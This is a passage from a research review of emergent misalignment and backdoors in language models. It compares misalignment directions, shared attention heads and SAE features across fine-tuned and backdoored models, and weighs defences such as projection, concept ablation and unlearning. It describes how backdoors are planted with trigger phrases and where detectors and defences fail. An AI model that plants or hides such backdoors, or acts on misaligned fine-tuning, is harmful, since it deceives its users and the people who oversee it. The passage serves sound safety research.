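Nadaf's judged results do not reproduce the original difference between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material. After 375 training steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the models trained on the educational version.

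Nadaf therefore uses a finer measure, the log-probability a model assigns to a prepared misaligned answer minus the log-probability it assigns to an aligned one. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, the first training step on insecure code shifted this margin towards misalignment more than the first step on educational code did. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared, and a step on harmless chat data was closer to the misaligned direction than a step on insecure code was.

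In another of Nadaf's controls, training on a mixture of bad data from four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 units, while a harmless mixture of the same size and variety raised it by 115. Most of the increase therefore did not depend on the data being harmful. The judge, however, rated 26.9% of answers as misaligned after training on the bad mixture and only 1.0% after the harmless one. The judged results are therefore much better evidence than the margins, and for code alone they show no effect of intent.

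### Three advice models and their attention heads

Models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful advice do resemble one another. Soligo and colleagues reported cosines mostly above 0.8 between misalignment directions from models trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. Nadaf later measured how fine-tuning on these same datasets had shifted the activations of three published models. The shifts scored 0.90 on an index of how far they share one direction, compared with 0.11 for randomly generated adapters of the same kind. Random adapters are a weak control, however, because they haven't been trained on anything. Three models trained on good medical, financial and sports advice would also have learned a common style of answering questions, and their shifts might be nearly as similar.

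Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the same parts of the model produce the shift. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the advice datasets. For each copy, they computed a difference-of-means direction from 50 misaligned and 50 aligned answers to the same questions. An attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the residual stream. Haseeb and Tahir inserted one head's output at a time from each copy into the original model and measured how far the activation at layer 23 turned towards that copy's direction.

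The same three of the 368 heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, appeared in the top five for every copy. Random rankings would almost never agree so well. To test whether the selected heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model as the copy generated text. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, based on 16 answers to each of nine questions. The random heads in the table came from the same layers as the selected ones.

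| Training data (Qwen2.5-3B, from Haseeb and Tahir) | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The heads clearly contribute to misalignment in the financial and sports models, and less so in the medical one. This experiment replaced all five heads at once, so it does not isolate the three that the models share. A second experiment tested those three by moving their outputs between models. On average, another model's heads restored 59% to 119% of the effect that a model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the shared heads function similarly in the three models, although the experiment used nine fixed pairs of answers rather than free text.

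Two features of the design favour agreement among the three models. Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the medical model's answers, so the directions describe how three closely related networks process the same texts. Some heads may also respond strongly to any fine-tuning on advice. Haseeb and Tahir did train a fourth copy on good medical advice, and replacing the medical model's five heads in that copy hardly changed its preferences. But they did not rank that copy's own heads, which would have shown whether the same three rank highest without any harmful data.

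### Where the directions disagree

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison of directions with more varied data. They trained Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on several datasets and computed a misalignment direction from each resulting model. Besides the familiar datasets, they used one in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the advice and chat data as programming exercises with the same content. For instance, a question about whether new supplements affect blood donation becomes a request for a function that returns the same bad answer.

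| Datasets compared (from Li and colleagues) | Model | Format | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | Same | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and financial advice | Olmo | Same | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | Different | 0.46 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | Different | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | Different | −0.04 |
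| Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | Qwen | Different | −0.12 |

Fine-tuning on dangerous medical advice and on bad taste in music produced nearly the same direction, though the subjects have little in common. Directions from the same medical content in two formats were much less similar. Format also affected the strength of the misalignment. Converting advice or chat data into code lowered the misalignment rate, and converting insecure code into advice raised it. The code version's rate was 52.5% lower on average.

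This weakening makes the cosines slightly harder to interpret, because a model that gives fewer misaligned answers yields a noisier direction, and noise lowers a cosine. Comparing two estimates of the same direction, each from half of the answers, would show how much noise lowers it. But noise alone cannot explain the results Li and colleagues got when they removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. That model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

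The code-derived direction is therefore not a weaker version of the medical one. It is unclear why removing it more than triples the rate. Part of it may restrain the medical model, or it may contain features of code whose removal makes the answers more coherent, so more of them pass the coherence threshold and are counted. Removing random directions would help distinguish these explanations. The test covers only one model and one pair of datasets, so the size of the increase may not be typical.

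The directions can differ even though Nadaf's persona subspace for code overlaps so well with the others, because the two studies measure different things. Nadaf changed the description of the speaker and kept the model fixed, whereas Li and colleagues trained the model. Before any fine-tuning, a model could represent recklessness in much the same way for code and medicine, and training on insecure code could still mostly change something else. Measuring how much of a code-trained model's activation shift lies in Nadaf's subspace would test this directly.

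### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues also offer an explanation for the uneven spread of misalignment. They recorded the original model's activations on 822 ordinary user prompts and on the training prompts, then measured each user prompt's distance from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the prompts that had been closer drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. (They chose the best layer for each model and averaged the scores over bins of up to 20 prompts. Both choices make the correlation look stronger than it would be for single prompts.)

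They take this as evidence against an evil persona. When they instructed the original models to act maliciously instead of fine-tuning them, the average correlation was only −0.08, but it was −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma-3-27B. In Olmo, the instructed persona showed as strong a distance effect as the fine-tuned model (−0.65), so the argument works for only some of the four models.

Zhang and colleagues, in their study of what shapes emergent misalignment, found a similar pattern in activations. They measured each prompt's shift by subtracting its activation before fine-tuning from its activation after. They then rebuilt the shifts on test prompts from the average shift on training prompts and the 128 main directions in which the training shifts varied. The cosine between the rebuilt and real shifts was about 0.7 to 0.9. The more a test prompt's original activations overlapped with those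 of the training prompts, the more similar its shift was to theirs. At layer 32, a simple curve relating the two explained 84% of the variation in shift similarity, compared with 3% when random directions replaced the training prompts' main directions. At the final layer, the curve explained only 26%.

So fine-tuning changes the processing of unrelated questions and training questions in much the same way. However, these measurements do not isolate the effect of harmful content. The reconstruction includes the average training shift, so anything that fine-tuning does to all prompts alike, such as changing the expected length of the answer, raises the score. A comparison by Zhang and colleagues adds to this concern. They built two datasets from the same chemistry forum questions, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Both produced some broad misalignment, although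 the downvoted answers produced more.

### Tasks matter more than domains

The advice datasets cover different domains but the same task. To separate the effects of domain and task, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues wrote data for every combination of three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation) (*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, 2026). They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of the 12 combinations and tested each copy on all 12.

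Misalignment spread readily across domains but less readily across tasks. It was usually strongest on the task in the training data, although it also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. Some tasks leave less room for harm. A summary of a maths passage, for example, can hardly be harmful without being incoherent. That would explain why some tasks always score low on misalignment, but not why the highest-scoring task depends on the training data.

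Askin and colleagues trained fresh copies of Qwen3-14B to match the word-by-word predictions of a misaligned copy. When the misaligned copy had learned to misbehave in medical tutoring, the new model gave misaligned answers to 65% of medical tutoring questions and 26% of sports summaries. When it had learned from sports summaries instead, the rates were 8.5% for medical tutoring and 24.5% for sports summaries. The order of the two question types reverses between the models, but it would stay the same if fine-tuning only strengthened one general tendency to which each question type was more or less sensitive.

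They also reproduced the pattern without personas, in a small model trained from scratch on artificial token sequences. Every task had two acceptable answers, neither of them harmful. They "aligned" the model to give the first answer, then "misaligned" it by fine-tuning on the second answer for one combination of task and domain. The switch to the second answer again spread more easily across domains than across tasks. Narrow training can therefore have broad effects even in a model with no representation of a bad character, though language models may still use one.

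This artificial setting also let them vary the pretraining data. On the hardest task, the spread to other domains rose from about 7% to 15% when they increased the second answer's share of the pretraining data from about a third to all of it. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. Pretraining can therefore affect how much the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread to other domains, at least for tasks the model has not mastered.

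Reversing misalignment depended less on the choice of data. Fine-tuning the natural-language models on good answers from almost any combination reduced misalignment to near zero, regardless of which combination had caused it.

### Images, and a low dimension without a baseline

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, extended the work to images. They fine-tuned the vision-language model Gemma3-4B on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions and took the worst of three answers to each, scored from 0 to 100 for misalignment. With a rank-128 adapter, the average score was 71 on questions about images and 41 on text-only questions. With a smaller, rank-8 adapter, the averages were 39 and 1. Here too the misbehaviour was strongest on inputs that resembled the training data, and a text-only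 test of the smaller adapter would have missed it almost entirely.

Gulati and Raval also report that ten directions contain 60% to 70% of the "misalignment information" in the activations. This figure does not support the claim that the misalignment is low-dimensional, because they decomposed the fine-tuned model's activations rather than the difference between those and the original model's. Activations are concentrated in a few directions with or without fine-tuning, and their formula does not subtract the average activation, which alone would produce a large first component. The same calculation on the original model might give a similar figure.

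In the steering experiment, subtracting the average difference between the two models' activations reduced the score on image questions from 71 to 50 at best, so one direction accounts for some of the effect, but far from all of it. A second round of fine-tuning, on harmless data from an unrelated domain, reduced the score to 41.

### The training method also matters

Nearly all these comparisons use LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. With rank-32 LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, but with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, only 0.3% were. On one set of test prompts, LoRA moved the activations towards the persona direction and full fine-tuning moved them away from it. On a second set, both methods moved them away,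 and full fine-tuning moved them further. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, however, caused broad misalignment, at a rate of about 19%. Whether training uses the persona direction therefore depends on both the dataset and the method.

Drake and Eberstadt also found that the direction's causal role depends on when one intervenes. Removing it from a finished model cut the misalignment rate from 21% to 10%. Steering away from it while training on bad medical advice raised the rate from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7B model, while random directions caused no increase. Each result held across three training runs. Nadaf relays their explanation that the optimiser compensates for the steering. If steering subtracts five units along the direction on every pass, training can add five units back through the weights, and these remain when the steering stops.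 Projection leaves nothing to compensate for, because it sets the component to zero whatever the weights produce. That may be why Nadaf's intervention worked and Drake and Eberstadt's steering backfired.

### Base model or data format?

A shared base model cannot by itself explain why some directions are similar. Olmo's medical, financial and code models all started from the same weights, but the cosine between the medical and financial directions is 0.77, while the cosine between the medical and code directions is −0.04.

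The base model still largely determines how susceptible a copy is, as the range from 0.565 to 0.001 in Domingues and colleagues' benchmark shows. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which traces misalignment back to individual training examples, reports that broadly the same examples are harmful across models, but that the most influential ones differ between model families and sizes. Some of the structure may come from pretraining. When Drake and Eberstadt added a persona direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining, the effect was real but small, with 2.83% of the second model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

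Data format explains the pattern of agreement much better. The high cosines, shared activation shifts and recurring attention heads all come from models trained on prose answers to users' questions. The pruning experiments, in which removing weights found with one domain protected against another, also used only advice. "Format" may be too narrow a term, since misalignment spread unevenly between the tasks in Askin and colleagues' grid even though all of them were in prose. The task the model performs seems to matter more than the prompt's subject. Content also plays some part. The cosine of 0.46 between the two versions of the medical data is too high for unrelated directions, though some of the similarity could come from other things the two models share.

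Copies of the same model, trained with LoRA on harmful advice in prose, change along nearly the same direction, and intervening on that direction or on the attention heads behind it reduces their misbehaviour. The claim of one shared direction fails on code, however, so it is not a general account of emergent misalignment. Even among the advice models, it is unclear how much of the similarity comes from harm and how much from learning to give advice. Settling this would take four fine-tunes of one model with the same settings, on harmful advice, good advice, insecure code and secure code. If the directions represent harm, those from harmful advice and insecure code should be more similar to each other than either is to the direction from the harmless data in its own format.

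## Comparing models given different backdoors

Most of the models compared in work on emergent misalignment learned to do similar things, so their similar internals are hard to interpret. Models given different backdoors can vary more in behavior. One backdoor can make a model refuse harmless requests, another can make it answer harmful ones, and a third can make it repeat a fixed sentence. A feature that drives all three behaviors is unlikely to represent any one kind of output.

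### Five recurring features

Mahmoud and colleagues planted seven backdoors in copies of Qwen3-8B. They made six with rank-8 LoRA: a jailbreak trigger, a trigger that makes the model announce that it is watching the user, a password lock, a refusal trigger, a country name that brings out harmful advice, and a trigger that makes the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. The seventh causes the same sentiment error, but they planted it with BadEdit, which edits the weights directly.

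For three of these (jailbreak, watching and password lock), they listed the ten SAE features that changed most from the clean model. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. The SAE has about 65,000 features, so if the lists were random, the chance of even one feature appearing on at least two of them would be less than 1 in 200.

Random lists are a weak baseline here too, because subtracting the clean model's activations leaves everything that fine-tuning changed, including changes unrelated to the backdoor. All three models had the same LoRA settings. The watching and password models were also trained on the same instruction dataset, and the team compared both with the clean model on maths problems from one collection. A feature on both of those models' lists counts as "shared", even if it is missing from the third model's list. The study has no matched control, which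 would be a model trained on the same data but with ordinary answers after the trigger.

### What steering shows

The team then steered the models along each feature's direction. In the table, the first number in each cell is the fall in attack success, in percent, when they suppressed the feature on prompts with the trigger. The second is how often amplifying the feature produced the triggered behaviour on prompts without the trigger. The team did not use the last four backdoors to choose the features.

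| Feature (Qwen3-8B, from Mahmoud and colleagues) | Jailbreak | Watching | Password lock | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, LoRA | Sentiment, BadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
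| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

Several features clearly affect backdoors other than the ones the team used to find them. No feature affects every backdoor, and suppressing and amplifying a feature often give conflicting results. For example, suppressing F3459 has no effect on the LoRA sentiment backdoor, but amplifying it causes the error on 89% of clean prompts.

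The password lock behaves differently because its trigger restores normal behaviour. Amplifying four of the five features unlocked the model without the password on 83% to 100% of prompts, but suppressing them never locked it again. Mahmoud and colleagues call this inverted polarity and suggest that the features control whether the model complies rather than whether it does harm.

The sharing does not depend on the SAE. Suppressing a difference-of-means direction from one backdoor also weakened several others, reducing attack success by 77% for refusal and 62% for watching, but it had almost no effect on either sentiment backdoor.

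### Backdoors or similar outputs?

Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the features as a "behavioral-mode switch" that different backdoors use to put the model into whatever mode the attacker chose. A simpler possibility is that these are the model's ordinary features for complying and refusing, and the backdoors use them because each backdoor makes the model comply or refuse.

The amplification results fit the simpler account fairly well. Four of the features bring out harmful answers in the jailbreak model and unlock the password model, but rarely make the refusal model refuse (1% to 11%). The fifth, F25828, makes the refusal model refuse 39% of the time, but works only 2% of the time on the jailbreak model and 3% on the password model. The country backdoor adds little variety because its output resembles the jailbreak's. The country model readily answered harmful requests without being trained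 to, and the team used the same harmful prompts to extract features from the country and jailbreak models.

Suppression is harder to explain this way. Suppressing F25828 stopped triggered refusals completely, yet it also reduced harmful answers by 89% in the jailbreak model and 81% in the country model. Suppressing a feature that simply promoted refusal should not do both. This is the best evidence for a common mechanism, but the steering tests count only successful attacks, so if steering turns a reply into nonsense, that counts as a successful defence. Suppressing random features of similar strength, and checking that the replies still make sense, would test for this.

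The sentiment results have a different weakness. The classifier has only two possible labels, so shifting its output toward the wrong one is enough to cause the attacker's error. All five features caused this error on at least 65% of clean prompts in the LoRA model, and a direction extracted from 50 yes/no questions, such as whether the model is malicious, caused it every time.

The two sentiment backdoors are a more useful comparison because they produce the same output, but one was made by LoRA training and the other by editing. Suppressing F33881 reduced the LoRA backdoor by 96% and the edited one by 42%. If the features represented only the output, steering should have worked equally well on both, so they may partly reflect LoRA training. The difference could also arise if the edited backdoor was weaker to begin with, which would leave less to suppress.

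Training by example also does not guarantee that a backdoor uses these features. The team replicated an experiment in which a model is trained on Israeli content dated 2027 and dishes from other countries dated 2024 to 2026. The model then favours Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027. Only two features activated strongly and reliably controlled this behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. The five features did neither.

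### Detection, and ablation during training

Mahmoud and colleagues also used SAE features to detect triggers. They trained a classifier on ten features from the jailbreak backdoor and applied it to other backdoors in the same base model. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random prompt with a trigger scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average AUROC ranged from 0.601 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.807 in Gemma-3-12B across six models. In most models, the classifier beat both the difference-of-means direction and a direction from the weight differences.

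These averages overstate the classifiers' performance because they include the jailbreak backdoor itself, omit the weight-edited one, and use the better of two classifiers for each model. For Qwen3-8B, the published average is 0.784, but it falls to 0.72 over the six backdoors other than the jailbreak. The weight-edited backdoor scored 0.523. On the watching backdoor in Llama, the two classifiers scored 0.211 and 0.431, both worse than guessing, so different backdoors can change a feature's strength in opposite directions. Running the same prompts through a clean model would show how much of the signal comes from unusual text in the prompt.

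To prevent the backdoors, the team used Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. Like Nadaf's projection, CAFT removes chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning. The team removed the directions of the shared features. In Qwen3-8B, attack success fell from 95% to 3% for the jailbreak, from 100% to 0% for watching, from 89% to 2% for the country trigger and from 100% to 9% for sentiment. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but must control the fine-tuning. CAFT was less effective against refusal backdoors and barely reduced attack success for the country backdoor in Gemma-3-4B (from 32% to 29%).

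Two details weaken the evidence that CAFT is selective. For the Gemma models, the team used CAFT with a tenth of their usual learning rate. If the ordinary runs kept the higher rate, some of the protection may come from the model learning less. The team also reports that MMLU scores hardly change, but the two larger Qwen models score about 25% with or without CAFT, which is chance on a four-option test. A failure to learn a new task would not show up in MMLU scores in any case. Nadaf's projection also stopped the model from learning its narrow task, so CAFT needs a test where the model must learn something legitimate while the features are absent.

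### Unlearning one backdoor and weakening others

Another way to test for sharing is to put several backdoors into the same model. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight, each with a trigger of three rare words. The triggers switch the text to French or German, make it positive or negative, add a fixed sentence naming Bob or Alice, or change it to upper or lower case. To unlearn one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, inserting that trigger in 1% of the samples and leaving the text after it unchanged.

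In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trigger or either case trigger also disabled the French trigger. Training on the same kind of text without triggers weakened none of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effect. The two fixed-sentence backdoors, however, still worked almost every time after the team unlearned backdoors of other kinds, although unlearning these two weakened some of the others.

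Bouger and colleagues warn that the model might have learned to ignore any odd sequence of three words. That could explain much of the transfer. But the Bob and Alice triggers have the same form and still worked, so the type of output evidently matters too.

They attribute this transfer to similar changes in activations. On prompts with a given trigger, they measured how far unlearning moved the activation of every attention head and MLP. They then compared the effects of unlearning that trigger's backdoor directly with those of unlearning a different one, and summed the differences across components. The smaller the sum, the less often the backdoor still worked after the other was unlearned. The rank correlations between these two quantities averaged 0.875 to 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models.

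This measure provides little evidence about shared directions because it compares only the sizes of the changes, so two orthogonal changes of equal size have a distance of zero. Successful transfer may also cause part of the correlation. Once a French trigger stops working, the model processes it much as it would after direct unlearning, because in both cases the model is about to continue in English.

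Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a defence on nearly the same idea in *Backdoor Collapse*. They add two known triggers that make a suspect model produce the same neutral phrase, then train the model to respond normally to them. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this reduced the average success rate of attacks triggered by a word, phrase or paragraph from 95–99% to 3–6%.

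Lin and colleagues also plotted the activations of one model after adding the new triggers. The old and new triggers formed a single cluster at the last layer, but not in the middle layers. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overwriting, in which the old trigger comes to produce much the same response as the new ones. The layers most important for the old backdoor also moved from around layer 18 to around layer 4, where those for the new backdoors were. So the later training created at least some of the shared structure, and the triggers may cluster at the last layer only because the model is about to give the same answer.

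### Language switches planted in pretraining

Researchers can separate a backdoor from its output when the model also produces that output for ordinary reasons. This is easy to do with Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Its developers planted two harmless triggers in the pretraining data, each a phrase of three Latin-sounding words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German.

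*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun et al., 2026) looked for the attention heads behind the language switch in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. It found one set of heads by comparing the real trigger with fake Latin phrases, and another by comparing a context in the target language with an English one. It then compared the top ten heads in each set using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the two sets shared three to six of their ten heads. Random sets would average less than 0.01.

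The trigger therefore seems to use heads that already help to choose the output language. In German, disabling the overlapping heads supported this by reducing the probability of the expected continuation much more than disabling random heads did. In French, it had no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it. The evidence for French in those models is therefore only correlational.

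The heads with the clearest overlap for French in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30 of 32. Earlier layers may handle the trigger differently. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the same model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. Many heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's tokens into the vector at its last token, each contributing at most about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers to the last MLP, which turns it into higher scores for French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

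In the middle layers, classifiers trained to tell French from English label the triggered activation as English, even though the model is about to write French. Corrupting that single token's activation at any layer stops the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French direction.

The claim of orthogonality is less well supported than the path. In the paper's measurements, the natural French direction is well defined only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger is hardest to detect, French and English sentences do not differ in a consistent direction, so there is no stable French direction to be orthogonal to. The results still show that a detector trained on ordinary French can miss this trigger in the middle layers. A backdoor can therefore share its final steps with a normal behaviour but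 look different in earlier layers.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) repeated the search with SAEs, using ordinary translation requests as a control for output. The selected features were active on the trigger but not on these requests or on random pretraining text. At layer 15 of the 8B model, features in the attention, MLP and residual stream activations could all identify the triggers almost perfectly, but only the residual stream features gave much control. Removing them reduced French continuations by 79 percentage points and German ones by 92, while removing the attention and MLP features had almost no effect.

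The difference between detecting a backdoor and controlling it matters for Mahmoud and colleagues' study because they selected features by how much the features changed. It also matters that they used public SAEs trained without the backdoors. Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on text with no triggers and found features at layer 15 that could switch the language. But passing activations through those SAEs was enough to break most of the backdoor, so they could not tell whether the features carried the trigger's signal.

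In the 8B model, at least one feature identified both the French and German triggers in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible, and the average Jaccard index was 0.37. The 1B model had no shared features. The translation requests rule out features for producing French or German in general, but the shared features could still respond to Latin-sounding phrases. Adding the fake triggers that Lasnier and colleagues used would test this.

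### Projecting out the trigger's direction

If a backdoor and a normal behaviour share their last steps, projecting those steps out may damage the normal behaviour or leave the backdoor working. In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) found that backdoors in image classifiers kept working after projection, even under conditions chosen to favour it. Yu estimated each trigger's subspace from 5,000 pairs of images with and without the trigger, then tried many ranks and strengths and chose the setting with the best balance of low attack success and high accuracy.

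Projection removed only one of four backdoor types. Attack success started near 100% and fell to 14% for a small patch in the corner of the image, but only to 68% for a slight warping, 89% for a faint blended pattern and 94% for a wave pattern. Removing a single direction completely worked best in every case.

The method had not missed the relevant direction. The one it found had a cosine of 0.93 to 0.97 with the vector that the classifier uses to recognise the attacker's target class. Finding that direction is not enough, because the prediction depends on scores. Suppose that the target class leads its nearest rival by a margin m, and that projection lowers the target's score by a and raises the best rival's by b. The prediction changes only if

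m < a + b

With a margin of 10, a drop of 6 and a rise of 2, the model still assigns the image to the target class. Yu reports a correlation of −0.98 between m − a − b and the share of predictions that change, but this follows almost directly from arithmetic and doesn't explain why some triggers produce larger margins. The near-parallel directions are more important because they show that a trigger's strongest direction can be mostly the direction of its output, which the model also needs to classify clean images of the target class.

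Language models offer more places to intervene, and projection can work well in them. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested it on LoRA adapters that make a model recommend malicious commands. For each adapted matrix, they measured how a trigger changed the adapter's output, then projected out the main direction of change. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this reduced attack success from 60% to zero. It also worked in five of the six other configurations, but had almost no effect in the last, Spark-X2.6-4B, where attack success went from 17.5% to 16.2%.

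A single backdoor in a single model can be one-dimensional in every matrix but have a different direction in each. Using one direction for all matrices with the same output size left attack success at 24%, because the average cosine between that shared direction and the individual ones was only 0.08 to 0.14.

The direction also wasn't specific to the trigger. Fu and Gao got nearly the same one by adding polite endings such as "thank you" to harmless requests, and projecting it out stopped the backdoor just as well. The adapter's low rank explains the similarity. A rank-8 adapter can change a matrix's output in only eight dimensions, and its B matrix amplifies one of them more than the rest, so even quite different changes in the input produce output changes in similar directions. The median cosine with B's strongest output direction was 0.92 for polite endings and 0.88 for real triggers.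 Two contrasts inside such an adapter may therefore give similar directions only because of its low rank and uneven amplification.

This makes the defence practical, since nobody needs to know the trigger, but it also means the defence is not very selective. The average squared cosine between the main trigger direction and the main direction for clean requests was 0.55, compared with 0.125 for random directions in eight dimensions. An alternative defence that protects the clean direction left the attack success rate at 27.5%.

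Fu and Gao also report that a projected adapter can pass every test with the trigger and still keep much of what the backdoor needs, because the projection removes only one output direction per matrix. Brief training on a few poisoned examples restored the backdoor faster than the same examples could plant it in a clean model. Setting the whole adapter to zero removed this advantage, but also everything useful the adapter had learned.

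## Mathematical accounts of why updates concentrate

Fu and Gao's adapters responded to triggers and polite phrases in similar ways partly because a rank-8 update has few output directions. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, yet Altaf found that its updates also have a stable rank well below that of noise. In several papers from 2026, researchers tried to derive this concentration from the mathematics of training.

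Much of it follows from the form of the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. For one weight matrix and one token, the gradient is δvᵀ, where v is the matrix's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use this form in one of their proofs. A step of plain gradient descent on N tokens, with learning rate η, therefore changes the matrix by

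ΔW = −η(δ₁v₁ᵀ + δ₂v₂ᵀ + … + δ_N v_Nᵀ)

This update writes only along the δ's and reads only along the v's, so it will have few strong directions if either set is nearly parallel. The v's come from what the model already computes, while the δ's depend heavily on the text that it is learning to produce. (Most fine-tuning uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each entry of the matrix separately and can add many weaker directions.)

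### Refusals that begin with the same word

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that refusal is easy to remove with one direction because refusals in training data tend to begin alike. Let h be the last-layer activation just before the model's reply, and let W be the unembedding, with one column w for each token. If the refusal's first token is r and the model's predicted probabilities are p, the loss on that token is −log p(r), and its gradient with respect to h is

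g = −w_r + Wp

Here Wp is the average of the output vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. A step against the gradient moves h towards w_r and away from that average. If every refusal opens with "I", then w_r is the same for every prompt, and the gradients are nearly parallel unless Wp varies a lot across prompts or cancels w_r. Wp cancels w_r once the model is almost certain to say "I", and the gradient then vanishes.

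To measure how varied the openings are, Labunets builds a matrix E with one row for each refusal. Each row has a 1 in the column for the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. The columns are orthogonal, and a column containing c ones has length √c, so these lengths are the singular values. With N refusals,

stable rank of E = N / (number of refusals with the commonest opening)

The stable rank is one divided by the frequency of the most common opening. If 100 refusals all begin with the same token, the stable rank is 100/100 = 1. If five openings occur 20 times each, it is 100/20 = 5. A few less common openings raise it only slightly. If 60 refusals begin with "I" and four other openings occur 10 times each, the stable rank is 100/60, or about 1.7.

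The gradients form the matrix (P − E)Wᵀ, where each row of P contains the model's predictions for one prompt. The subtraction and the multiplication can each change the stable rank. If the model makes nearly the same prediction for every prompt, P adds a common direction to all the gradients. In Labunets's measurements, this made the stable rank at the last layer level off quickly as the openings became more varied.

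### From the last layer to the middle layers

The most effective refusal directions in OLMo 2 1B come from the middle of the model, around layers 7 to 10 of 16, so the argument also has to work there. Backpropagation carries gradients to an earlier layer by multiplying them by a Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Let κ be the condition number of J, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. For a matrix of gradients G, Labunets proves that

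(stable rank of G) / κ² ≤ stable rank of GJ ≤ κ² × (stable rank of G)

A layer that stretches every direction equally has κ = 1 and leaves the stable rank unchanged. But the argument requires all prompts to share one Jacobian, and attention makes the Jacobian depend on the prompt. It also requires κ to be small. Even κ = 2 allows the stable rank to change fourfold at each layer, or by a factor of 65,536 over the eight layers from 15 to 7, but the stable rank of 80 gradients cannot exceed 80.

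Labunets acknowledges that the bound can become uninformative and directly measures how the stable rank of the gradients changes between layers. One experiment used the same 80 prompts throughout and varied the number of different refusal openings from 1 to 16. The stable rank rose by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5 from layer 15 back to layer 7 in every case, so variety at the last layer does reach the middle layers. But the shared Jacobian is only a rough approximation. With 16 openings, the best single linear map using 20 directions left about 35% of the energy in the layer-7 gradients unexplained, even on the examples used to fit it.

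Training moves the weights, so the gradient with respect to an activation is also not the same as the change that training makes to it. Labunets therefore took one tiny training step on each example, recorded the change in the activation, and restored the weights. In a second experiment that varied the prompts as well as the openings, the stable rank of these changes was on average 17% lower at layer 7 than at layer 15.

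### Tests on OLMo 2 1B

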